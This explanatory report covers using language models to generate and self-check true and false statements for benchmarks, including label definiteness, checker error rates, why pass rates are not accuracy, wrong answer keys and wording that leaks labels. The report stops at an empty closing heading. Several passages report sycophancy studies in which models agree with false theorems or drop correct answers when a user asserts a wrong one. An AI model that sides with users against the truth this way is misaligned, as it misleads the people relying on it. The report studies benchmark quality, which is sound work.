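# Using a language model to verify generated true and false statements in a benchmark: what the self-check can and cannot catch

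## How a question and answer become a true and a false statement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with recorded answers that researchers use to compare language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most benchmarks ask questions, but some present statements and test whether a model can tell the true ones from the false, or whether it will go along with a false one under pressure. One way to build a benchmark of statements is to take questions with recorded answers and have a language model rewrite each question and answer as a short context, a true statement and a false statement. The builders then ask a language model, sometimes the same one, to check that the first statement is definitely true, the second is definitely false, and the context contains the background a reader needs.

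This report calls the source question the reference question and its recorded answer the reference answer. The generator is the model that writes the statements, and the checker is the model that confirms them. When one model does both, the confirmation is a self-check. Each item in the finished benchmark consists of a context, a statement and a label that records the statement as true or false. Each reference question yields two items with the same context, one labeled true and the other labeled false.

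### Why builders want statements

Researchers were turning questions into statements before today's models existed. In *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) trained a system to convert question-answer pairs into declarative sentences. They used it to produce more than 500,000 examples for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another.

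One reason to turn questions and answers into true/false statements is that responses are easier to score. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, put the same questions to models in four formats. A simple rule could usually extract the verdict from a true/false reply, while a panel of three models had to vote on every open-ended one. A benchmark of statements mostly doesn't need that panel for scoring, though its builders still rely on model judgement earlier, when they check the items.

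Statements also let builders balance the labels. If half the statements are false, a model that always answers "true" scores 50%, no better than guessing. Pairing statements can also control for wording. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, needed data in which only truth separates the two classes, so they built pairs that differ in a single name, such as Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army (true) or in the Marine Corps (false). Slight cues other than truth remain even in these pairs. On statements about people's given names, a classifier that saw one statement at a time scored 0.85 (guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1) because the spelling revealed the answer.

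Tests of honesty need statements for a different reason, which is that identifying a lie requires knowing both what is true and what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) therefore builds each test around a proposition known to be true or false, and compares what the model asserts with its answer when it is not under pressure to deceive. It scores accuracy separately, so a model that repeats a falsehood it believes counts as inaccurate rather than dishonest. Liars' Bench, the dataset used in an experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), asks models whether simple statements about cities, elements or animals are true, and instructs them either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A statement stays in the set for a given model only if that model judged it correctly under at least four neutral prompts.

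Wu and Wei also used their pairs to study sycophancy, the tendency to side with a user against the truth. A user puts forward the true or the false version, in one of ten styles from a hedged guess to emotional pressure, and the assistant agrees in identical words either way. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) had a model turn competition problems into false theorems and then asked other models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, went along with the false theorem 29% of the time. Newer models do much better on a harder, related test. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) base false claims on recent research papers, and on their August 2026 edition GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved one.

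In all these tests, a wrong label reverses the result on that item. A second reviewer checked 100 of the BrokenMath problems and found one "false" theorem that might be true. Every model had tried to prove it, so if it is true, the benchmark scored them all as sycophantic for responding correctly.

### Why a model does the checking

The reason to use a model for checking is that human review takes time and money. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, estimate that experts spent 200 hours labelling the feedback that five models wrote on 366 faulty student programs. Liu and colleagues ended up with 142,104 question variants, and people reviewed only a sample. Model checks can also come first, which leaves people less to read. For one monthly edition of their benchmark of final-answer questions, Dekoninck and colleagues pay about $100 for model calls and spend one day on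 human review.

A better reason is that the checker has the answer. Petrov and colleagues made it a design rule that a reader with the original problem and solution should easily see why the altered theorem is false, while a reader without them should find it plausible. Confirming a label should therefore be much easier than passing the test, so the checker need not be stronger than the models the benchmark will later examine. This argument about difficulty needs measurements to support it.

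Some benchmark builders don't use a model to write or label statements. Wu and Wei, for example, filled 37 handwritten sentence templates with facts from a database. Templates work for facts of the form "X was born in Y", but not for a physics problem with four conditions. For material like that, builders use a model to write the statements and then have to check them.

### The steps, with a falling ball

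An example of a reference question is how long a ball dropped from rest at a height of 20 m takes to reach the ground, with no air resistance and a gravitational acceleration g of 10 m/s². The reference answer is 2 seconds, because a body falling from rest covers ½gt² in time t, so 20 = 5t² and t = 2.

Builders first have to decide whether a question is suitable for conversion. Questions that ask for the "best" or "most suitable" option often become statements with no stable truth value. Liu and colleagues began with 80,694 multiple-choice questions, and screening for this and similar faults left 30,669. The question about the falling ball passes because it has one numerical answer and states its conditions.

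The generator now writes a context, such as "A ball falls from rest from a height of 20 m. There is no air resistance, and g = 10 m/s²." The model under test will never see the question, so the context has to replace it. The generator then writes a true statement, "The ball reaches the ground after 2 seconds", and a false one, "The ball reaches the ground after 4 seconds". Four is a good number for the false statement because it is plausible but wrong. A careless solver gets it by stopping at t² = 4, but in 4 seconds the ball would fall 80 m.

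Then the checker receives everything at once. The prompt below is an illustration and comes from no published dataset.

> Here are a question and its correct answer, followed by a context and two statements.
>
> Question: Someone drops a ball from rest at a height of 20 m. There is no air resistance, and g = 10 m/s². How long does the ball take to reach the ground?
>
> Correct answer: 2 seconds.
>
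> Context: A ball falls from rest from a height of 20 m. There is no air resistance, and g = 10 m/s².
>
> Statement A: The ball reaches the ground after 2 seconds.
>
> Statement B: The ball reaches the ground after 4 seconds.
>
> (1) Given the question and the correct answer, is statement A definitely true?
>
> (2) Given the question and the correct answer, is statement B definitely false?
>
> (3) Does the context contain the essential background for judging both statements without the question?
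>
> Answer yes or no to each.

If all three answers are "yes", the builder keeps both statements. If any answer is "no", the builder can discard the pair or send it back for rewriting. Liu and colleagues, who used different models for reviewing than for writing, allowed three attempts at each variant before dropping the source question. Dropping the whole pair keeps the labels balanced. If the builder discards only the failed statement, and false statements fail more often than true ones, the benchmark will end up with more true statements than false ones.

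### What "definitely" asks for

A reference question and answer can establish a statement, contradict it, or leave it undetermined. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the first two relations as R ⊨ c and R ⊨ ¬c, where R is the reference and c the claim. Failing to establish a claim is weaker than contradicting it, because the reference may leave the claim undetermined.

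| Statement | The reference… | Definitely true? | Definitely false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ball reaches the ground after 2 seconds. | establishes it | yes | no |
| The ball reaches the ground after 4 seconds. | contradicts it | no | yes |
| The ball is red. | leaves it open | no | no |

If the prompt asked only whether statement B is true, and the builder took "no" as confirmation of the label "false", the red ball example would pass. Some well-known schemes group contradicted statements with ones the source doesn't settle. The annotator instructions in *SuperGLUE* (2019), a suite of language-understanding tests, call for "False" whenever the first text does not necessarily imply the second. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) likewise uses one verdict, "Not Fully Supported", for both contradicted claims and claims the source never addresses. This grouping is suitable for finding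 out what a text supports, which is the purpose of both schemes, but not for labelling a statement as false.

The three-way wording goes back at least to the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Paid workers read the caption of a photo, without seeing the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the examples of animals outdoors (definitely true), puppies running to catch a stick (might be true) and pets sitting on a couch (definitely false, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once). Each worker wrote all three captions, so the labels were balanced. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language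 Inference* (2024) used nearly the same instructions as a prompt for language models.

Bowman and colleagues also had about a tenth of the pairs checked by four more workers, who chose among the three labels instead of confirming a proposed one. The majority chose the writer's intended label for 91.2% of the pairs and a different label for 6.8%. The rest had no majority. Agreement was lowest for captions that might be true, at 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for definite falsehoods. So people, too, have the most trouble telling whether a statement is open or is definitely true or false.

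Part of the trouble is that whether a statement is true depends on what it refers to. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if they are about the same boat and the same sinking, so Bowman and colleagues tied each pair of sentences to a single scene. In the falling-ball example, the context specifies which ball and which fall are meant. "The ball reaches the ground after 4 seconds" is false for that fall but would be true for a ball dropped from 80 m.

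Replacing a question's recorded answer with a different one is certain to produce a false statement only if the question has a single correct answer. If the question asks for a planet with rings and the recorded answer is Saturn, replacing it with Neptune produces a statement that is labeled false but is true, because Neptune also has rings. Wu and Wei used only relations in which each subject has, as nearly as possible, one correct value. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) took its false statements from multiple-choice options that the questions' writers had already marked as wrong.

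The checker's answer can depend on how much outside knowledge it may use. "The ball lands at 20 m/s" appears nowhere in the reference, but it follows from gt = 10 × 2, and most people would call it established. If the true statement also included the true remark "and on the Moon it would take about 5 seconds", the reference would not establish that part. A strict checker should then answer "no" to the first question in the prompt, while a checker that asks only whether the whole statement is correct should answer "yes". Valjakka and colleagues tested both criteria on 900 answers with human labels for factual correctness. Replacing the strict prompt with one about factual correctness brought the model judges closer to the human labels in most combinations of judge and answering model. The judges graded free answers, not prepared statements, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but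 a prompt for checking prepared statements must also choose between the two criteria.

### Two ways for the checker to be wrong

| | The item is sound | The item is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| The checker approves | correct approval | false confirmation |
| The checker rejects | false rejection | correct rejection |

A sound item can contain a false statement. For example, the item with the 4-second statement is sound if its label is "false" and its context is complete, and a good checker approves it. The item is faulty if the label is "true" or the context omits the height. A false confirmation puts a faulty item into the benchmark, which is worse than losing a sound item to a false rejection.

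If a checker approves 870 of 900 sound items and 40 of 100 faulty ones, it judges 93% of the 1,000 items correctly. Its false rejection rate is about 3% (30/900), but its false confirmation rate is 40% (40/100). *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) advises against choosing a model judge by overall accuracy, because a judge can score well overall while doing badly on a rare class.

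Papers on model judges use several names for these quantities. Jain and colleagues report a true positive rate, the share of valid outputs that a model approves, and a true negative rate, the share of invalid outputs that it rejects. The false rejection rate is 1 minus the true positive rate, and the false confirmation rate is 1 minus the true negative rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the medical terms sensitivity and specificity for the same pair. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses "false-positive rate" for the share of incorrect answers that the verifier accepts, which is the false confirmation rate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses false-accept and false-reject rates. In most of these names, "positive" means that the item being judged is good. Collot and colleagues point out that sensitivity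 and specificity swap when the positive class changes. For Valjakka and colleagues, a positive is a hallucination, so their false positive is a good answer that the judge flagged, which is a false rejection.

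## How published datasets run the check

Liu and colleagues ran a check much like the falling-ball prompt on tens of thousands of exam questions. Each source question had to be rewritten in four formats: true/false statements, fill-in-the-blank sentences, open-ended questions and reworded multiple-choice questions. The source questions came from six benchmarks in English and Chinese, and ranged from primary-school level to science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly about 65% of the time.

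### Four models in rotating roles

DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B shared the screening, writing and checking. All four models first voted on whether each source question was suitable for conversion. A question needed three votes to stay, which cut the set from 80,694 questions to 30,669.

The screening prompt excludes questions that make poor statements, such as those that leave out context needed to judge whether the statement is true. It also excludes questions that would make good statements but don't suit the other formats. For example, "Which of the following is not a metal?" has many correct answers once the options are removed, so it fails as an open-ended question, but "Sulfur is not a metal" would work as a true statement. Someone building a dataset of only statements could therefore keep more questions than Liu and colleagues did.

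Each surviving question then needed twelve variants, three in each of the four formats. One of the four models, picked at random for each variant, generated it by combining the question with the correct option for a true statement or a wrong option for a false one. This design has no separate context, so the statement itself has to include the background. The example in the prompt is a small open economy with output of 1,000, consumption of 700, government spending of 150 and investment of 250 − 1,000r, where the interest rate r is 5%. Investment is then 200, and net exports are 1,000 − 700 − 150 − 200 = −50. The true statement repeats all the figures and concludes that net exports are −50. A false one would give 50, 150 or −150, the question's wrong options.

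Two of the other three models, also picked at random, then reviewed the variant. Each was given the source question and answer, the new statement and its proposed label, and eight criteria to apply. One criterion is close to the "definitely" in the falling-ball prompt: "The answer must be clearly True or False, not both." Another covers the essential background: "The question must be understandable without additional context." Each reviewer returned a 1 if the statement met all the criteria and a 0 otherwise, with a short reason. A single score is easy to act on, but it doesn't distinguish wrong labels from missing background, so finding out how common each fault is requires reading the reasons.

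The review prompt also requires the label to be factually correct, which the falling-ball prompt doesn't. When the recorded answer is wrong, a reviewer that detects the mistake can reject the statement, whereas a checker that follows only the reference has to approve it.

A variant stayed if both reviewers approved it and failed if both rejected it. If they disagreed, the fourth model, the arbitrator, read both reviews and decided. A variant therefore needed approval from two of the three models that hadn't written it. The arbitrator's prompt describes it as "the last line of defense for quality control" and includes an instruction to look for defects that the reviewers overlooked. But the arbitrator saw only the variants on which the reviewers disagreed, so it never checked a defective variant that both reviewers approved.

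The three attempts allowed per variant also gave faulty variants more chances to pass. If all three attempts failed, the source question was dropped, along with any of its variants that had passed. This left 11,842 questions, or 39% of those that passed the screening and 15% of the original 80,694. These questions yielded 35,526 true/false statements, a quarter of all the variants.

A question was kept only if all twelve of its variants passed, so 61% of the screened questions could be lost even if the models got most of the rewriting right. If variants failed independently and at the same rate, a success rate of 92.4% per variant would produce this loss, because 0.924¹² ≈ 0.39. Failures probably cluster in awkward questions, in which case the average success rate was lower. The published totals don't show how many questions were lost because of their true/false variants.

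### What people found in the variants that passed

Three people then rated a sample of the variants, answering yes or no on five criteria.

| Criterion | What the raters judged | Positive ratings | Variants approved by all three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-containedness | whether a reader can judge the variant without the original | 90.67% | 73.47% |
| Answer preservation | whether the recorded answer still fits the rewritten question | 91.67% | 81.12% |
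| Meaning preservation | whether the variant asks the same thing as the source question | 97.83% | 93.88% |
| Scorability | whether it is clear what counts as a correct answer | 98.83% | 96.43% |
| Clarity and naturalness | whether the wording is fluent and easy to follow | 99.67% | 98.98% |

The two weakest results were for self-containedness and answer preservation, which matter most for a benchmark of statements. The ratings combine all four formats, so the error rate for true/false statements alone could be higher or lower.

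The table also gives an upper limit on how often the raters agreed on a fault. On self-containedness, 9.33% of the ratings were negative, which is 28 negative ratings per 100 variants, since each variant had three ratings. About 27 variants in 100 received at least one negative rating, so nearly every objection came from only one rater. At most about 2 variants in 100 can have had two raters who agreed that something was missing. On answer preservation, there were 25 negative ratings per 100 variants, spread over about 19 variants, so at most about 7 can have been rated negatively by a majority of raters.

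The share of variants with missing background is therefore about 27% if one rater's objection is enough, and at most about 2% if a majority must object. We can't tell from the ratings which figure is closer to the truth, because a lone objector may be the only rater who noticed a missing condition, or may be too strict.

Liu and colleagues take the ratings as confirmation that their filter removes most of the problematic variants, but they would also need ratings of the variants that the models rejected. A filter could end at 91.67% whether it removed many wrong answers or hardly any, depending on how good the variants were before filtering.

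### Where the false statements come from

A generator can write a true statement by repeating what the reference establishes, but to write a false one it needs something the reference rules out. A wrong option from a multiple-choice question is a good source when the options exclude each other, as the figures for net exports do, but a poor one when the question asks for the best of several defensible answers.

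*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) is an example of the second kind. The study tested whether 27 models keep their own answer when a user or a document asserts a different one. To make the assertions comparable, Li and colleagues used fixed sentence frames in which only the answer changes, so "The answer is bank, I assume" becomes "The answer is department store, I assume". For a more natural version, GPT-4o wrote one claim per question with a gap for the answer. The wording around the gap had to stay the same in all four sentences made from the claim, a correct one and a wrong one for each source. Fixed frames prevent differences in style from revealing which claim is true. Li and colleagues report no check of the finished sentences.

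When two statements have the same wording apart from the answer, the one labeled false may still be true. One question asks where a revolving door serves as a security measure as well as a convenience. The recorded answer is a bank, and the false version says that "it also serves as a security measure at a department store". Many readers would accept that. The question asked for the best of five places, but the statement mentions only one, so readers can't compare it with the others.

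This did little harm in the experiment, because the models still had to choose among all five options. In a true/false benchmark, the same sentence labeled "false" would be a faulty item. Li and colleagues used the tested model's own wrong answer or, if the model was right, the wrong option it ranked as most likely. This method probably makes such cases more common, because these options are more likely to be defensible than wrong options picked at random.

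Arithmetic questions are safer. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven, and she sells the rest for $2 each. She makes $18, so the claim that she makes $64 is certainly false. But the sentence written around the answer still has to fit it. The prompt for GPT-4o gives "Janet sells 16 eggs at the farmers' market daily" as its example of a correct claim. If this is the same Janet, that claim is false, because she sells nine. GPT-4o's own sentences about her used the dollar amounts and were right.

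Wu and Wei took their false answers from other subjects in the same database, for example by giving one soldier another soldier's military branch. They dropped one relation because they could find a suitable false answer for only 758 of its 1,657 subjects. They also dropped facts in which the subject and the answer share a word, because the overlap reveals the answer.

Labels taken from a database rather than a model can still be wrong if the database is wrong or out of date. One of three pairs that Wu and Wei sampled at random includes the statement "Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson is married to Russell Edward Brand", labeled "true". Hudson is the singer Katy Perry, and the couple divorced in 2012. A checker given the database entry as its reference would have to approve the statement.

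Builders can also start from a true statement and add an error. *Encyclo-K* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with statements from 62 university textbooks. People took screenshots of passages, and a model that reads images extracted a self-contained statement from each. Filters removed 4,038 statements that contained images, referred to other parts of the book or were ambiguous. DeepSeek-R1 then rewrote each of the remaining 21,525 statements to include an error. The prompt included suggested strategies, such as reversing cause and effect or changing a detail, and an instruction to make errors that even outstanding students would have to think about.

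One original explains how to solve Ax = b by multiplying both sides by the inverse matrix A⁻¹, which gives x = A⁻¹b. The altered version multiplies only the left side and gets x = b. The model also had to state the error, so a reviewer can compare the two versions and see whether that error is there. This makes the result easier to check than a statement built from a wrong option.

Liang and colleagues report no model check of the false statements. After removing those that were too short, they had 21,494, and people read a random 200 of them. The reviewers judged all 200 false, though in five the stated error didn't match the text. This is a good result, but up to about 1.5% of the full set, or some 320 statements, could still be true (at 95% confidence). The result also depends on the reviewers' ability to recognize subtle errors in graduate-level material, and the dataset was designed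 so that its annotators need no expertise in the subject. People read less than 1% of the model-written false statements, although three annotators read every true statement taken from the textbooks.

### What the checker has in front of it

In Liu and colleagues' pipeline, the reviewers can compare the statement with the source question and answer. Wu and Wei had a different purpose and gave their model no reference. They needed facts that a model knows for their sycophancy dataset, since a model that agrees with a false claim out of ignorance isn't being sycophantic. They showed the statements to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and asked whether each one was true. They kept a pair only if the model answered "yes" to the true statement and "no" to the false one.

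This two-sided rule prevents a model from passing pairs by always giving the same answer. A model that says "yes" to everything gets every true statement right but passes no pairs. Of 575,922 pairs, 71,708 passed, or about 12%. Tossing a coin for each statement would pass 25%, so the small model probably gave the same answer to both statements in most pairs.

Wu and Wei didn't intend this filter as a check on labels, and it would be useless as one, because it would throw out 88% of a set whose labels are mostly right. The result shows that a model checking statements from memory can reject sound items because the facts are obscure. The rule also leaves open whether "no" means false or merely not established. This ambiguity matters less for their facts, which have close to one correct answer each, than it would for the red ball.

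Even a larger model, which has more factual knowledge, can have trouble without a reference. When Liang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 their statements one at a time, without the textbook, it judged 69.28% of them correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. DeepSeek-R1 had also written the false statements, so a model can't always find errors that it introduced itself. It dates from January 2025, and current models would presumably do better.

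Builders also have to decide whether the checker should see the proposed label. Liu and colleagues showed it to their reviewers, but Wu and Wei didn't show it to their small model. The people who validated the Stanford corpus didn't see it either.

There is some evidence that a suggestion can sway a model. Li and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly on its own and added a wrong assertion from a user or a document. On average, the models kept their correct answer in only 31% to 41% of cases, depending on the dataset and the source of the assertion. Those models had no reference answer to consult, and most of them had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first, so a checker that can see the reference should be much harder to mislead. Still, hiding the label takes no extra work, because the builder can ask whether the statement is true, false or undetermined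 and compare the reply with the label afterwards.

### Why a pass rate is not an accuracy

Papers often support a dataset by reporting how many of its items a checker approved. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent*, did this for a benchmark that tests how well AI agents remember long conversations. They planned each step of a conversation as a structured record, such as an assistant proposing a particular hotel for the first day, and a model then turned the record into dialogue. To check that the dialogue matched the plan, they had gpt-4.1-mini, in a separate call, compare 200 randomly chosen records with the dialogue generated from them. Half the records came from conversations about travel plans and half from debates. The model approved 199 of the 200 (99.5%).

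The same model had written the travel dialogue, which made that half of the test close to a self-check. A different model, gpt-5-mini, had written the debates. The task differs from confirming a true/false label, so the 99.5% figure is weak evidence of how often a checker would approve statements. But any check of this kind is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Yang and colleagues call the 99.5% a success rate, but it doesn't show how many of the 200 pairs were sound. They didn't plant any errors in the sample, so nobody knows how many faulty pairs there were for the checker to find. At least three situations would produce the same result:

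| Faulty pairs among the 200 | What the checker did | Accuracy of the checker | Faulty pairs among the 199 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | rejected one sound pair | 99.5% | 0 |
| 1 | rejected the faulty pair | 100% | 0 |
| 20 | rejected one faulty pair and approved 19 | 90.5% | 19 |

In the last case, the false confirmation rate is 95% and almost a tenth of the approved pairs are faulty. A checker that approved every pair without reading it would have scored higher, at 100%.

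The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let e be the share of faulty items, a the false rejection rate and b the false confirmation rate. Then

pass rate = (1 − e)(1 − a) + e·b

accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − a) + e·(1 − b)

The first term is the same in both and counts the sound items that the checker approves. The pass rate adds the faulty items that it approves, while the accuracy adds the faulty items that it rejects. As the checker misses more errors, the pass rate rises and the accuracy falls. A pass rate depends on three unknowns, so it can't determine any of them alone unless it is close to 0% or there is other information about the items.

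The other datasets show that a pass rate can differ greatly from the quality of the items. Liu and colleagues removed every variant that failed their review, so the finished corpus has a pass rate of 100%, yet 8.33% of the human ratings on answer preservation were negative. Wu and Wei's filter passed only 12% of pairs, although most of the pairs' labels were right.

To find the checker's error rates, someone has to identify the faulty items without relying on the checker. Yang and colleagues also had people read four of the shorter conversations and answer the benchmark's questions about them, and their answers matched 98.25% of the recorded ones. This is better evidence, because the readers worked out their own answers instead of approving ones they were shown. But it concerns the recorded answers and doesn't show how many of the 199 approved pairs were faulty.

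## What the check can detect in theory, and how many errors remain

A checker that sees only the reference question, the reference answer, the context and the statement can detect a fault if these texts conflict with each other or with the label. Some faults always cause a conflict, but even a better checker won't find the ones that never do unless it also knows something about the subject.

### Faults that conflict with the reference

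In the falling-ball example, the question specifies a height of 20 m and no air resistance, and the reference answer is 2 seconds. Each fault below conflicts with that information.

| Fault | Example | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped label | "The ball reaches the ground after 2 seconds" has the label "false". | The statement matches the reference answer. |
| Altered number | The context gives a height of 30 m. | The question gives 20 m. |
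| Lost negation | The context includes "There is air resistance." | The question rules out air resistance. |
| Undetermined statement | "The ball is red" has the label "false". | The reference leaves the color open, so the statement isn't definitely false. |

A careful reader can find swapped labels, altered numbers and lost negations without knowing any physics. Undetermined statements are harder because the checker has to notice that information is missing.

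A generator can also produce a true statement when it is meant to produce a false one. Liang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 introduce six types of error: substituted concepts, reversed causes, altered details, shifted times, logical contradictions and changed scope. An altered detail usually contradicts the original statement, but a change of scope may not. For example, changing "All mammals breathe air" to "Some mammals breathe air" produces another true statement. A checker can detect this failure because the original implies the new statement. Failures with reversed causes are harder to detect. Illness can lead to poverty and poverty can lead to illness, so reversing either claim produces another true statement. The original neither implies nor rules out the reversed version, and a checker can easily label it false just because it is reversed.

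### Wrong reference answers

Suppose the answer key gives 4 seconds for the falling ball because whoever solved the problem stopped at t² = 4. The generator then writes "The ball reaches the ground after 4 seconds" as the true statement, and it may well write "after 2 seconds" as the false one. A checker that follows the key confirms both labels, though both are wrong. To catch the mistake, the checker would have to solve the problem itself or, for a fact such as a birth year, already know the answer.

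Errors of this kind spread from one benchmark to the next. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They looked for items on which stronger models agreed with the recorded answer less often than weaker ones, and read the most suspicious. Some recurring errors were inherited from a benchmark's source. For example, wrong answers from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reappeared in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants. Turning questions into statements also multiplies errors. One wrong key produces two faulty items in the falling-ball design and would produce three wrong true/false labels in Liu and colleagues' dataset.

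Land and Bikel also found labels that were correct only under the rule used to produce them. Some builders insert an error into one of two responses and label the other as better, even when the altered response is still more useful to the reader. A true/false benchmark has the same problem if it labels a statement "false" only because the builder asked the generator for a false one.

### False statements that are true

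Some questions have more than one right answer. If a question asks for a moon of Jupiter and the recorded answer is Europa, the generator may label "Ganymede is a moon of Jupiter" as false, even though it is true.

A strict checker can reject this item because the answer "Europa" doesn't rule out Ganymede. But the prompt presents Europa as the correct answer, which suggests that other answers are wrong. That inference works for the falling ball, where 2 seconds excludes 4 seconds. It fails for moons because the question has several right answers, but the checker has to recognize this itself when the answer key lists only one. Builders can make the fault easier to catch by listing every accepted answer or by asking the checker whether another answer could be correct.

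Ambiguous questions cause the same problem. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) includes the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" This could mean who played the girl in the 2003 film, but the tested model answered about the characters themselves. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which graded the answer, ignored the reference and accepted it. This was an error under the rules, the only one in the 30 verdicts that the researchers reviewed. But the judge had identified a reasonable reading that the reference didn't cover, as a checker of false statements must.

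An answer key that was correct when written can become wrong when facts change. Taipei 101 was the tallest building in the world in 2005, so a benchmark made from a question written that year could label "The Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world" as false, though it has been true since 2010. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) classifies questions by how often their answers change and by whether that rate depends on circumstances. Benchmark builders could use such a classification to find the questions that need a date. Adding "in 2005" to the Burj Khalifa statement would keep its truth value from changing.

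An outdated context can make the problem worse. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that old passages tend to lead models to give obsolete answers, even though the models might have answered correctly without them. A checker that reads a context written from an old answer key could be misled in the same way.

Questions about the "best" or "main" answer can also produce statements that are labelled false but are true or disputed. If the answer key gives the system of alliances as the main cause of the First World War, a generator may write "Nationalism was the main cause of the First World War" as the false statement. This contradicts the key, so the checker approves the label, but many historians would call the question open. If the generator also drops the word "main", the statement becomes "Nationalism was a cause of the First World War", which is true by most accounts. The checker can detect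 the missing word by comparing the statement with the question, but it can't determine from the key whether the question of the main cause is settled.

### Following the reference or using knowledge

Detecting wrong answer keys, additional right answers and outdated facts requires information from outside the reference. A builder could tell the checker to use information learned in training, but then the checker's own factual errors could also affect the results.

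| Reference answer | Checker's own answer | If it follows the reference | If it follows its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | correct approval | correct approval |
| right | wrong | correct approval | false rejection |
| wrong | right | false confirmation | correct rejection |
| wrong | wrong in the same way | false confirmation | false confirmation |

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested something close to the last column. Its judges first answered each question and then used their own answers as the reference for grading other models. They graded better on questions they had answered correctly, and worse on the others because they penalized correct answers that differed from their own.

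Whether it is worth discarding sound questions to remove wrong keys depends on the checker's accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and the checker answers 90% of questions correctly whether or not the key is right. If it rejects every question on which it disagrees with the key, it catches at least 45 of the 50 wrong keys but also rejects 95 sound questions. A checker that is right 99% of the time catches nearly all the wrong keys and rejects only about 10 sound questions. Results are probably worse in practice, because difficult questions are likely to cause mistakes by both the people who write keys and the models that check them.

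A checker told to follow the reference may not do so. Models usually follow ordinary reference answers. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026), a model that graded answers against a reference agreed with people on 97.5% of 3,212 annotations. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) deliberately replaced the reference answers in four question sets with wrong ones, then asked 13 models to grade answers against the reference in the prompt. For each question, one answer matched that reference and another didn't.

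On science questions, replacing the reference answer with a random one of the same type reduced GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. When the wrong reference matched a model's own mistaken answer, the model graded about as accurately as it did with the original reference. The models could therefore do the task, and their errors came from the conflict between the reference and what they had learned. The drop was larger for stable facts than for fast-changing ones, presumably because models are more confident about facts that have been true for a long time.

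Lee and colleagues count these refusals as failures because the task was to follow the reference. But if a benchmark's answer key were wrong, the same refusal would correctly reject it. GPT-4o's refusals would expose many wrong keys, while GPT-5, which follows instructions better, would confirm most of them. So a benchmark builder can't rely on a stronger checker to flag a wrong key unless the prompt asks it to.

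The models' tendency to override wrong references is also less useful for catching real errors in answer keys, because those errors are usually plausible and the models followed plausible wrong references more often than random ones. On the science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 77.1% with plausible replacements and 49.8% with random ones.

Changing the prompt helped only partly. A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on random replacements in the science set from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased that loss to 66.2 points, but reduced the loss on plausible replacements from 22.0 points to 17.8.

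It is therefore better to ask the checker two separate questions than to rely on one instruction. The checker can first solve the source question without seeing the key, then judge whether the label follows from the key. If its answer differs from the key, a person can look at the question. Liu and colleagues' reviewers combined both tests into a single score, so a rejection doesn't show whether the key was wrong or the reviewer was mistaken.

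### Wording that gives the label away

A checker that reads one item at a time can't detect patterns across the dataset. If the generator tends to use certain words in false statements, a model can learn to recognize false statements by those words. The benchmark then won't test what its builders intended, even if every item is sound.

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave language models the same instructions as the Stanford corpus's workers, so each model wrote a true, an open and a false caption for every original caption. They then trained a small classifier to predict the label from the new caption alone. It was right 86% to 96% of the time on captions by three different models and 72% of the time on the human-written captions. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

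One reason was that GPT-4 kept reusing the word "swimming" to make captions false. This worked because the source captions mostly describe activities, and people who are hiking can't also be swimming. The word appeared more than 16,000 times in GPT-4's captions, and 92% of those uses were in definitely false captions. A simple word-counting classifier could get more than 60% of the labels right using only ten well-chosen words.

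A hand check of 100 of GPT-4's definitely false captions also found every label correct. A perfect checker would have approved all 100, leaving the pattern in their wording. The effect is probably smaller when the false statement changes a single number in a fixed sentence, as in the falling-ball example, because the generator has less freedom. Builders can measure it by training a classifier on the statements without their contexts. If the classifier does much better than guessing, the wording reveals the labels.

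### How many faulty items remain

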